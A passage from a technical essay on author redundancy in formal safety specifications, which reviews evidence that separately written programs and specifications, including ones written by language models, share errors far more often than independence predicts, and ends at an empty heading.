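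A program receives inputs, but nobody runs a specification, so it is not obvious what a situation $x$ should be. The most natural choice is a complete run of the system. Littlewood and colleagues do something similar for reactor protection software, where one "demand" covers the whole course of an emergency as the sensors record it. A specification permits or forbids each run, and it mishandles the run if that verdict is wrong. It mishandles an unsafe run by permitting it, so $E[\theta^2]$, taken over unsafe runs, is the probability that both teams' specifications permit the run. This part of the transfer from programs to specifications seems sound.

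The source of the probabilities $Q(x)$ is less clear. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. A verifier instead checks every run that the world model allows, however rare. In use, the AI system's choices also help determine which situations arise. So no single demand profile is available when the teams write their specifications.

The inequality holds even if the profile is wrong. For any fixed set of weights that add up to one, the average of $\theta^2$ is at least the square of the average of $\theta$. An assessor could weight situations by how often they will occur, by how much harm they would do, or equally, as in the example of 500 behaviours. Under any such weighting, authors who draw on the same population will share more errors than independence predicts, unless difficulty is constant.

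However, the size of the excess depends heavily on the weights. In the worked example, hard situations make up 1% of use, and the authors err together 70 times as often as independence predicts. If hard situations made up 10% of use, the factor would be about 10, and if they made up 0.1%, it would be about 110. The probability of a shared error changes a hundredfold between those last two cases. $\theta(x)$ is also hard to estimate, because that would take many separately written specifications of the same intent, and a real project will have two or three. An assessor can therefore use the model to reject a claim of independence, but not to calculate a replacement figure.

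Another problem is that $\theta(x)$ makes sense only if there is a right answer for $x$. Littlewood and colleagues note that judging whether a program has failed typically requires a specification of its intended behaviour for every demand. The teams have no such specification, because they are writing it. If nobody has decided what should happen when the operator clears the alarm after one second, neither team's verdict on that run is an error, and difficulty is undefined. The model can apply only to situations on which the people responsible have a settled view, or would reach one if asked. The broken cable is one such situation, since everyone would agree that the battery should not charge during a fire.

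The derivation depends on teams erring independently in a given situation, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects meet it. Developers often have a similar education and use the same reference books, and a clarification of the specification reaches every team. Salako and Strigini ask which of these influences actually violate the assumption.

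The effect of a shared source document depends on what the assessor knows. Suppose both battery teams work from one hazard analysis, and the assessor knows that it leaves out broken cables. Every team that reads it is likely to miss the requirement. The omission raises $\theta$ for that situation, and the derivation still holds. A real assessor doesn't know whether the document has left something out. In that case, one team's error is evidence that the document is incomplete, which makes the other team's error more likely even in a situation the assessor has fully specified.

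Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Take one particular hazard, and suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the hazard analysis omits it. If the analysis omits the hazard, each team misses it with probability 0.9, and if the analysis includes it, each team misses it with probability 0.01. Then

$$P(\text{one team misses it}) = 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.055,$$

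$$P(\text{both miss it}) = 0.05 \times 0.9^2 + 0.95 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.041.$$

If the teams' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.003. The true figure is nearly 14 times higher, even for a single hazard, where difficulty cannot vary between situations. The calculation has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's, but with uncertainty about the document in place of variation between situations. Over many hazards, the two effects add together. Their theorem already rules out independence for teams drawn from one population, and it therefore understates the shared errors of teams whose common source may be wrong.

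A hazard analysis written in prose leaves the teams some room to differ, because a careful reader can notice an omission. The example therefore gives each team a 1 in 10 chance of catching it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a case without that room, in which both checking paths imported the same constants.

Teams should not simply share as little as possible. Salako and Strigini point out that correcting an error in a common document removes a likely cause of faults in every version, though the correction may also lead all the teams to see the problem in the same wrong way. If a further review of the hazard analysis reduces the chance of an omission from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, the probability that both teams miss the hazard falls from 4.1% to 0.8%. The battery is then safer, even though the teams err together 23 times as often as they would if their errors were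 independent, up from 14 times before the review.

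## What have experiments found about coincident errors?

Researchers have run experiments on N-version programming since the 1970s. The most informative ones count how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Very few experiments have asked separate teams to write the specification, so most of this evidence applies only indirectly to errors in writing specifications.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

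By the mid-1980s, engineers were using paired programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and to run railway signals in Sweden. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set would have removed the same common faults from all of them.

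The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. The experimenters compared all 241 values that each program produced with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson don't state how many such inputs independence would predict, but the failure rates they report imply about 127. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

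The discrepancy is much larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas the same failure rates would imply fewer than one such input if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The difficulty model predicts this pattern.

One pair of programs illustrates the problem for premise 3 of the assurance argument. A program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs, even though it failed on only 0.2% of inputs overall. The students who wrote them lived on opposite sides of the United States. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's programs.

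### Same mistakes and same failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. One fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of the two values. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of those same inputs.

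This fault is an incomplete case analysis, the same kind of mistake a specification author makes in forgetting the broken alarm cable. Knight and Leveson blamed the omission on a poor grasp of geometry, not on the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Programmers can make the same mistake without their programs often failing together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

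In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to their causes and found that apparently different logical errors also produced correlated failures. Some special cases among the inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. The researchers concluded that minor changes to the development process would probably do little to prevent correlated failures.

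Bishop describes how this happened in a later NASA experiment, in which 20 programs computed a vehicle's acceleration from several sensors. One module in each program had to decide which sensors were faulty. Two programs with unrelated faults in this module could both use the wrong set of sensors, and their errors tended to coincide because both appeared when a sensor changed status. Unrelated mistakes in specifications may well coincide in the same way. In the battery example, this is likely when an operator clears the alarm before the battery has stopped, because several clauses of each formula depend on the order of events at that point.

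Some of the dependence in the 1986 experiment may come from the structure of the problem. Suppose an output is true if any of several conditions is true. A program that miscalculates one condition still gives the right output whenever another condition is true. The error affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Independent errors in two programs can therefore cause them to fail together. Bishop calls this *error masking*. He estimates that it could raise the rate of coincident failures in the interceptor problem by a factor of ten or a hundred, and suggests that the problem could be close to a worst case. But shared failures also limited the benefit of redundancy in the NASA problem, which offered little scope for masking.

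Masking should be less of a problem for gaps in specifications, though this is an inference from their form. Many safety specifications are lists of requirements, and an acceptable run must satisfy all of them. Suppose Team A gets the first requirement wrong and Team B gets the second wrong. An unsafe run that Team A's first requirement allows still violates Team B's correct version of it. If the system must satisfy both specifications, a gap remains only where both teams get the same requirement wrong.

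### The dispute over method

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the 1986 result. They said the experiment had measured a casual process and "classroom programmers", its problem was too small, and its 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous version of his method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed to their experiment at UCLA, where six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. Only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

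In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed UCLA's published method and isolated the programmers in the same way. Their programs were also more reliable than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They argued that independence is a claim about *failures*, but the UCLA group had counted identical *faults* and had not analysed failures. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's 1986 specification was six pages long and described only what the program had to do.

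The best evidence supporting Knight and Leveson was the NASA experiment, to which four universities contributed. David Eckhardt, a co-author of the difficulty theorem, led the group, which included Kelly. The group used a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. This largely answers the criticism that the 1986 result was an artefact of careless development.

The critics had a better case on the *number* of shared errors. In the figures Bishop collects, the largest group of similar faults spanned five of the 20 NASA programs. In a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which used a strict communication protocol and much heavier testing, no similar fault appeared in more than two of 12 programs. Voting among three of these programs reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 13, compared with about four in the NASA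 experiment. Careful management seems to prevent many shared errors, but it doesn't make the remaining errors independent.

Aviation regulators require critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however well designed, can justify assuming that errors are independent at such levels of reliability, because nobody can run enough tests to observe coincident failures that rare.

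### Does imperfect redundancy pay?

The 1986 data can also support a case for redundancy. According to the Knight and Leveson reply, single programs failed at an average rate of 0.0007 and groups of three at an average rate of 0.00004, an improvement by a factor of about 17. Based on the individual failure rates, the improvement would have been a factor of more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. A developer would still have gained reliability by using three programs, but an assessor who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the gain.

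Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed these data to compare developing one good version with developing several. Boeing concentrated on one exceptionally good software channel for the 777, while Airbus relied at least partly on several different ones. In the published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton concludes that diverse channels are significantly better than even the best single one, particularly where failure is expensive, and that they are cost-effective in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average".

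The developer's choice also depends on what one team could achieve with the same money. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with an alternative. In it, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. This makes sense if the people who design tests overlook the same cases as the people who write programs. It also gives the developer some reason to hire a second team, because more testing by the first may not find the faults that its programmers and test designers both miss.

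Hatton's argument therefore supports paying for author redundancy, but it doesn't support multiplying the teams' error probabilities.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Each combination produced one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then tested these 48 on a million random inputs.

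More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 produced the 429 coincident failures already mentioned, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is not fairly comparable with the tenfold excess in 1986, because one very poor program raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. It failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 85 of the 115. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures among them, while independence would predict fewer than three.

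The programs also often failed on the same inputs. The experimenters compared every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The proportion was not much higher for pairs from the same system, at 34 out of 52. Using different programming languages made little difference either, with 81 of 146 such pairs failing on exactly the same inputs.

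Together, these counts give 121 identical pairs among 21 programs, which is possible only if 16 of the programs share one failure pattern and two others share another. Those 16 almost certainly failed on the same 419 inputs, because that number recurs among the coincident failures in each language and in the worst voting results.

Voting among three programs reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. About 68% of the 17,296 possible triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The experimenters reasonably count this as a practical benefit, but much of it is protection against the one very poor program. Without that program, the mean for a single program would have been about 173.

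The worst triples still failed on 419 inputs. A triple chosen at random has about a one-in-four chance of including at least two of the 16 programs with the common pattern, and these two outvote the third even if it is right. Taking two programs and trusting them only when they agree is closer to the author redundancy described earlier. About one pair in ten would come entirely from the group of 16, and those two programs would never disagree.

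None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so a developer who happened to choose Codex would have done better than with most voting arrangements. But the developer would have known this only after running a million tests against a trusted reference program.

The experiment is limited to one small problem and one program for each combination of agent, model and language. The models probably share much of their training material. The experimenters list this as a possible source of common failures, but the experiment was not designed to separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty.

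### Shared misconceptions and ambiguous wording

Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The common failure pattern arose mainly because many of the programs computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points, instead of the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains them.

These circles can differ greatly in size. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which almost lie on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them, the circumcircle, has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that they don't.

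The specification was clear on this point, but the programs replaced the concept it described with a more familiar one that often gives the same answer. People writing safety specifications could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the intent is that a battery must not overheat. Both teams might limit its average temperature, because that is the usual measurement, although a single hot cell can start a fire. Comparing their specifications would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain it.

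*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* traces a different group of errors to ambiguous wording. Two conditions involve the angle formed by three points, but the specification leaves unclear whether to measure that angle or the one on the other side. The two readings give the same answers in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different ones under the specification's rule for comparing numbers at limited precision. Some of the Gemini programs used one reading and the reference program used the other.

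Errors from ambiguous wording and errors from common misconceptions call for different remedies. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, separate authors have a fair chance of choosing differently, and comparing their work then exposes the ambiguity. If an author has a common misconception, clearer wording may not help, and a second author from the same population probably has it too. The paper's introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its analysis describes the much more common circle error as an implementation mistake.

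It isn't always obvious whether an error comes from the specification or from the programmers. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault of 1986, which involved angles and limited precision, to the programmers' poor understanding of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues attribute a rather similar discrepancy to the specification, which they had reused word for word. An assessor who reads that an experiment found few "specification errors" should therefore check how the experimenters distinguished them from programmers' errors.

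### When people write more than one specification

Errors that began in the specification tended to persist, even where only the programs were separate. Bishop reports that in a German experiment on a reactor shutdown system, 12 of the 104 known faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed only two of these 12 but more than nine-tenths of the others, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults were specification faults.

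Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of how much it contributes. A few older experiments come close to measuring this.

#### Three notations, one author

In 1983, Kelly and Avizienis reported an experiment at UCLA in which programmers wrote 18 versions of a program from three specifications. One specification was in English, one was in OBJ (a formal specification language), and one was in PDL (a notation for program designs).

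One person wrote all three specifications, so this did not test author redundancy. Knight and Leveson therefore describe the specifications' independence as "syntactic only". Different notations may lead programmers to misread different things, but they protect much less against a mistake in the author's own understanding, which can pass into all three specifications.

The results were not encouraging. The experimenters found 21 related faults. A single program failed on 27% of the 100 test cases on average, and a group of three failed on 20%. Knight and Leveson acknowledge in their reply that the test cases may have been deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Nobody tested the failures for independence.

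#### Three teams, one requirements document

The Project on Diverse Software (Bishop and colleagues, 1986) is more informative about how separate teams interpret the same intent. Teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland, working with good quality control, wrote programs for a simple reactor protection system from two different specifications. When the experimenters ran the programs against one another, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements document.

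Five of these seven faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the document differently. The other two appeared in two programs. If we treat the document as a statement of intent and each program as a team's interpretation of it, most of the authoring errors were not shared between teams. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for author redundancy. But it rests on seven faults in a simple system, and a mistake made by all three teams would have produced no disagreement for the experimenters to notice.

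It also supports comparison over voting. Wherever two programs shared a fault, a vote would have selected the wrong answer, while a comparison would still have revealed a disagreement. Hickey gives a modern example of the same problem. Only one of the four main versions of his drawing application did what he wanted when a user turned the black component of a colour up to 100%. The other three discarded the remaining components, so the user could not get the original colour back.

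In a follow-up, the experimenters modified the programs so that they could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults, they compared how often the failures coincided with the rate that independence predicts. Some pairs coincided far more often than predicted, and most of these were related to the known problems in the requirements document. Other pairs coincided far less often. Bishop explains that in such a pair, one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so one program was always right when the other was wrong.

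Specifications have an exact counterpart, since gaps cause errors only on unsafe runs and over-restrictions only on safe ones. If Team A makes a requirement too lax and Team B makes it too strict, they can never both be wrong about the same run. One could try to produce this by telling one team to forbid anything doubtful. No experiment has tried this with specifications, and it would help only with requirements the strict team thinks of.

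#### Two formal specifications

The design closest to author redundancy comes from C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who worked on safety systems for nuclear reactors. According to Knight and Leveson, Ramamoorthy's group obtained two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent before any programming began. The check exposed faults in the specifications, which the group then repaired.

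The project shows that comparing separate formal specifications can find real errors, but the researchers assumed the two specifications were independent instead of testing this, so their results can't show how many errors the specifications shared. They later treated the programs as correct whenever the outputs agreed, so they would also have missed any mistake the programs shared.

#### Recurring errors in temporal logic

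In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi studied the mistakes that individual learners and researchers make in temporal logic, the kind of language used in the warehouse and battery examples. They used three written surveys and a round in which people talked through their answers. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. Translating English into formulas, which is what a specification author does, was the most common source of errors.

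Several misconceptions recurred, and researchers made errors similar to those of learners. For example, people left out an "always" that they took for granted, or read "until" as the weak form. The second mistake is why the warehouse vehicle's specification forbade waiting forever. If such habits are common, two competent authors may well make the same mistake in the same clause. But the study covered individual answers to short questions, and it did not measure how often two teams writing a whole safety specification would make coincident errors.

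#### How direct is the evidence?

The table lists what people wrote separately in each study, and whether anyone tested their errors for independence.

| Study | What people or agents wrote separately | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 programs from one specification | Rejected |
| NASA | 20 programs from one specification | Rejected |
| *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* | 48 accepted programs from the 1986 specification | Rejected |
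| Kelly and Avizienis | 18 programs from three specifications by one author | None |
| Project on Diverse Software | 3 programs from one requirements document | Compared pairs of faults; results varied widely |
| Ramamoorthy and colleagues | 2 formal specifications | None; assumed |
| Greenman and colleagues | Answers to short questions about temporal logic | None |

None of these studies measures how often separate teams leave the same gap in a safety specification. The three that clearly reject independence concern programs, and the one with two separately written formal specifications did not test for shared errors. More generally, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, note a lack of empirical evidence that formal methods are effective.

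To test this directly, researchers would give many teams the same written safety intent, collect a formal specification from each, and compare how the specifications classify runs that a separate panel had already classified as safe or unsafe. The runs would have to include hazards that the written intent doesn't mention, such as a broken alarm cable. Otherwise the experiment would miss the omissions that all the teams are most likely to share.

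## How much independence can two authoring teams claim?

Without direct measurements of the errors that specification authors share, an assessor has to judge the teams' independence by how they worked. *Organisational separation* means that the teams had different employers, did not communicate and did not see each other's drafts. It is easy to confuse with the statistical independence that the multiplication requires.

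An auditor can check organisational separation. Contracts identify the employers, access logs record who opened which file, and dated drafts show who wrote what before a meeting. Statistical independence is harder to check because it concerns all the specifications that teams like these might have written, and a project produces only one pair. The teams also correct the errors they find, so any errors left in that pair are unknown.

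The dependence also has to be very small before multiplication is safe. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called *error consistency*. It compares how often two predictors are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If two authors each err with probability $p$ and their error consistency is $k$, rearranging the definition gives

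$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + k\,p(1-p).$$

The probability that both authors err is the product of their individual error probabilities when the correlation $k$ is 0, and they always err together when $k = 1$. If each errs with probability $p$ of 1 in 100, a $k$ of only 0.1 makes shared errors 11 times as common as they would be at $k = 0$. To keep shared errors within twice that rate, $k$ must be no more than about 0.01. This limit shrinks as the authors make fewer errors, and no contract or access log can establish a correlation that small.

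### What separated teams still share

Both teams need a statement of the intent. If it is ambiguous, they may at least read it differently. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or deleting every number that appears twice. A mistaken intent is worse. If the battery's cells can ignite within one second of an alarm, two faithful specifications will both allow the fatal two seconds. The project can't remove this source of error, because teams with different intents would be specifying different things. It can only ask the people who hold the intent to check it, and Lahiri argues that nobody else can say whether a specification is right.

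If both teams work from the same hazard list, any hazard missing from the list will probably be missing from both specifications. The project can remove this shared source of error by having each team do its own hazard analysis. In the earlier example, if the two analyses omitted hazards independently, the chance that both teams miss the hazard would fall from 4.1% to 0.3%. The real reduction would be smaller, since both sets of analysts would probably read the same accident reports.

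Industry standards mainly provide numbers and definitions. Suppose a standard allows battery cells to reach 60°C, but a new type of cell becomes unstable at 55°C. Two teams that copy the limit will make the same error. The law often requires them to comply with the standard, but one team could work out a limit from test data before comparing it with the published figure.

If both teams use the same specification language, some requirements will be awkward to write, and the teams may simplify them in the same way. A bug in a shared tool can also affect both specifications, such as a translator that turns the weak "until" into the strong one. The project can give the teams different languages and tools, but someone then has to translate the specifications before comparing them. Changing the notation does little to correct an author's misunderstanding of the problem, as the UCLA experiment with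 three notations suggested.

The teams' training is harder to change. Two control engineers who learned to monitor average temperature may both overlook a single hot cell. Pairing a control engineer with a fire investigator would probably help, but the investigator may make more errors overall when writing temporal logic.

Incentives can lead both teams to make the same kind of error even if they know different things. Suppose the developer pays each team when the verifier accepts the system. A specification that is too strict delays payment, but one with a gap doesn't, so both teams have a reason to weaken clauses they are unsure about. A project can reduce this pressure by having an insurer or regulator employ one team, or by paying outsiders for the gaps they find.

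### A shared world model

The world model is the most serious common source of error, because it limits what either team can write. A specification refers only to the model's variables. Let $h(w)$ be the run that describes a real history $w$ in those variables alone. If $h(w_1) = h(w_2)$, every specification written in those variables classifies $w_1$ and $w_2$ the same way. If one history is safe and the other unsafe, the specification misclassifies one of them, whoever writes it.

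The battery model might have three variables: *alarm*, *charging* and *clear*. On an ordinary afternoon, the battery charges and there is no alarm. The same is true during a fire with a broken alarm cable. The two histories produce the same run, so a team could forbid the second only by forbidding ordinary charging as well. No sensible team would do that, so this situation has a difficulty of 1.

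Adding a variable may not be enough. Suppose the model includes *fire*, but every fire in the model sets off the alarm. Team B can correctly require the battery to stop charging within two seconds of a fire and stay stopped. But the verifier checks only the runs that the model allows, and the alarm works in all of them, so a controller that responds only to the alarm will pass. If the real alarm fails, that controller can keep charging the battery during a fire, even though the specification is correct and the proof is valid. Adding more specification authors can't prevent this, because the error is in the model.

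Even a variable that both teams use correctly can have the wrong meaning. *Charging* might record that the controller has ordered the battery to charge, but the hazard depends on whether current is flowing. If a switch welds shut, current can continue after the controller orders charging to stop, and both specifications will classify the battery as not charging. Both can also make the same mistake if they depend on one neural network to decide what counts as a person. Coarse time steps can cause errors too, since a model that advances one second at a time can't represent a surge lasting a tenth of a second.

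A project can remove the shared model by having each team build its own. The verifier must then prove that the system meets Team A's specification in Team A's model and Team B's specification in Team B's. Comparing the specifications also requires translating between their vocabularies. The teams will still use the same physics textbooks and sensor data, so both models will probably have some of the same omissions.

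An option that takes less work is to involve the teams before the model exists. Each team separately lists the quantities it would need to state the safety intent, and the modellers include everything on either list. If only one team thinks of the alarm cable's condition, both can then refer to it in their specifications. This gives the vocabulary some of the redundancy that the specifications are supposed to have, though it doesn't correct a false assumption about how the cable behaves.

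Run-time monitoring offers a further check. According to Ammann, ARIA's current programme includes tools that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report anomalies. Such a monitor would catch a reading that the model rules out. But a dead alarm line produces the same readings as a quiet day, so the monitor would also need a thermometer or a regular test signal on the cable.

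Other parts of the programme could increase how much the teams share. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation on which people can express and combine models from many fields, and wants organisations to share verified components. Two teams could build different models on that foundation and compare them more easily than they can now. But if both use the same ready-made model of an alarm system, anything missing from it will also be missing from both teams' models.

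### The nuclear industry's checklist

Nuclear regulators have asked for decades how different two safety systems are. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which Preckshot wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The last column below adapts them to specification teams. This adaptation is an inference, since the method concerns equipment and software.

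| Kind | In a reactor | For two specification teams |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different people design or maintain each system | Different authors, managers and advisers |
| Design | Different approaches solve the same problem | One team lists forbidden states, the other formalises timelines |
| Software | Separate groups write different programs for the same goal | Separate groups write the formal text |
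| Functional | Different physical functions have overlapping safety effects | One specification stops the charging, the other requires cooling |
| Signal | Different measurements trigger protection | One specification relies on the alarm, the other on cell temperature |
| Equipment | The systems use sufficiently unlike equipment | Different languages, libraries and verification tools |

The original battery teams do well on the human and software rows, but they have no diversity on the signal row because both formulas depend on *alarm*. An assessor working through the table would therefore have a reason to ask about the cable, even if neither team had thought of it.

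Later research by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports giving this row extra weight. Its 2010 report, *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, identifies flawed requirements as a cause of common failures in any technology, and describes signal and functional diversity as particularly well suited to protecting against them. To use either, the project would have to state the intent broadly, as "do not feed a fire" rather than "stop charging when the alarm sounds", which leaves no room for a second signal.

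Preckshot also warned that apparent differences may be superficial. Two manufacturers can use the same chips, or even sell the same circuit board under different labels. Engineers once paired a relay that tripped when it received power with one that tripped when it lost power, but this gave less protection than they had expected. In software, a single "not" can produce the same supposed difference. If one team specifies permitted runs and the other specifies forbidden runs, the difference could be just as superficial if both start from the same list.

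None of the six categories measures how often two systems fail together. The 2010 study aimed to determine how much diversity is enough, drawing on reactors in several countries and on practice in aerospace, aviation, chemical plants and railways. It sorted acceptable strategies into three families: analogue technology alongside digital, two distinct digital technologies, and two variants of one technology, such as different microprocessors. The three families came from industry practice and expert judgement. The researchers did not find it feasible to develop a comprehensive measure of diversity, but they produced a tool for comparing strategies.

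Companies applying for approval had often relied on human diversity, the category most like hiring a second specification team, because they found it the least uncertain to defend to the regulator. Preckshot wrote only that separate designers "may reduce the possibility of similar design errors", and cited the Knight and Leveson experiment as a warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is still devoted to common failures from hidden design defects.

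### When language models write the specifications

AI makes it very easy to add a second author. A developer could have one company's language model write the first specification and another company's model write the second, and could fully document that the two were written separately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models each answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

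Using models from different companies made only a modest difference. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other characteristics such as accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often. When both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, agreement was about 13 points higher on Helm but only about 5 points higher on HuggingFace. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

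These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't be used as the probability that Team B errs when Team A has erred. A specification classifies a run as either safe or unsafe, so two authors who both misjudge an unsafe run necessarily agree. The assessor therefore needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel and colleagues come closer, because their measure adjusts for the agreement that two accurate models would show by chance. They extended error consistency to count different wrong answers as disagreements and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They then divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. A developer who chooses the two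 best models available may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors, though this could still be the right choice because those models also make fewer errors.

Both studies used models that are now old, but newer results are no more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all of them failed together on about 1 question in 60. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 1 question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

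Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used, and found 160 questions that every model missed. On one of these, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. These flaws are unlikely to explain much of the overlap, since 160 is a small fraction of more than 12,000 questions. But in a study of specifications, a mistake by the panel judging the runs could also make correct specifications appear to share an error.

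#### Two wrong specifications from one model

Multiple-choice questions are very different from safety specifications. The closest evidence comes from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), in which Dai, Liu and colleagues asked language models to turn English descriptions of programming tasks into formal logic. They used a solver to check whether pairs of incorrect specifications were logically equivalent.

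One task was to find the last position at which a list of numbers falls, or to return −1 if it never does. In 30 attempts, one model wrote a correct specification five times. Eight times it wrote a specification that allowed −1 even when the list did fall. A program could meet that specification by returning −1 for every input.

Two incorrect specifications from the same model were equivalent 25% of the time on HumanEval+, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 10% of the time on the harder LiveCodeBench, averaged over three model settings. Dai and colleagues then had the model write each specification in two specially constructed languages. Both languages could express every one of the model's first attempts, but renaming symbols was not enough to turn a formula in one into a formula in the other. The rates fell to 22% on HumanEval+ and 6% on LiveCodeBench. Building the languages from random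 halves of the first attempts worked less well for selecting correct specifications.

Using different languages can reduce shared errors, but many remain. Dai and colleagues point out that the work in both languages contained fragments of the same first attempts, which could carry an early mistake into both. They also paired each model only with itself, so the experiment didn't test what a second company's model would add.

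These figures probably understate the problem for safety, because two specifications can share a gap without being equivalent. The two original battery formulas differ on several runs, so this test would not count the broken cable as a shared error.

Using models from two companies gives some protection. A fault peculiar to one model, such as a bad update, is less likely to affect both specifications, and the different-company pairs that Kim and colleagues studied shared somewhat fewer errors. But the two models' training is still related, and using different companies does nothing about a shared intent or world model. Many programs from different agent systems also failed on exactly the same inputs in the 2026 coding-agent experiment.

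#### A human team with the same assistant

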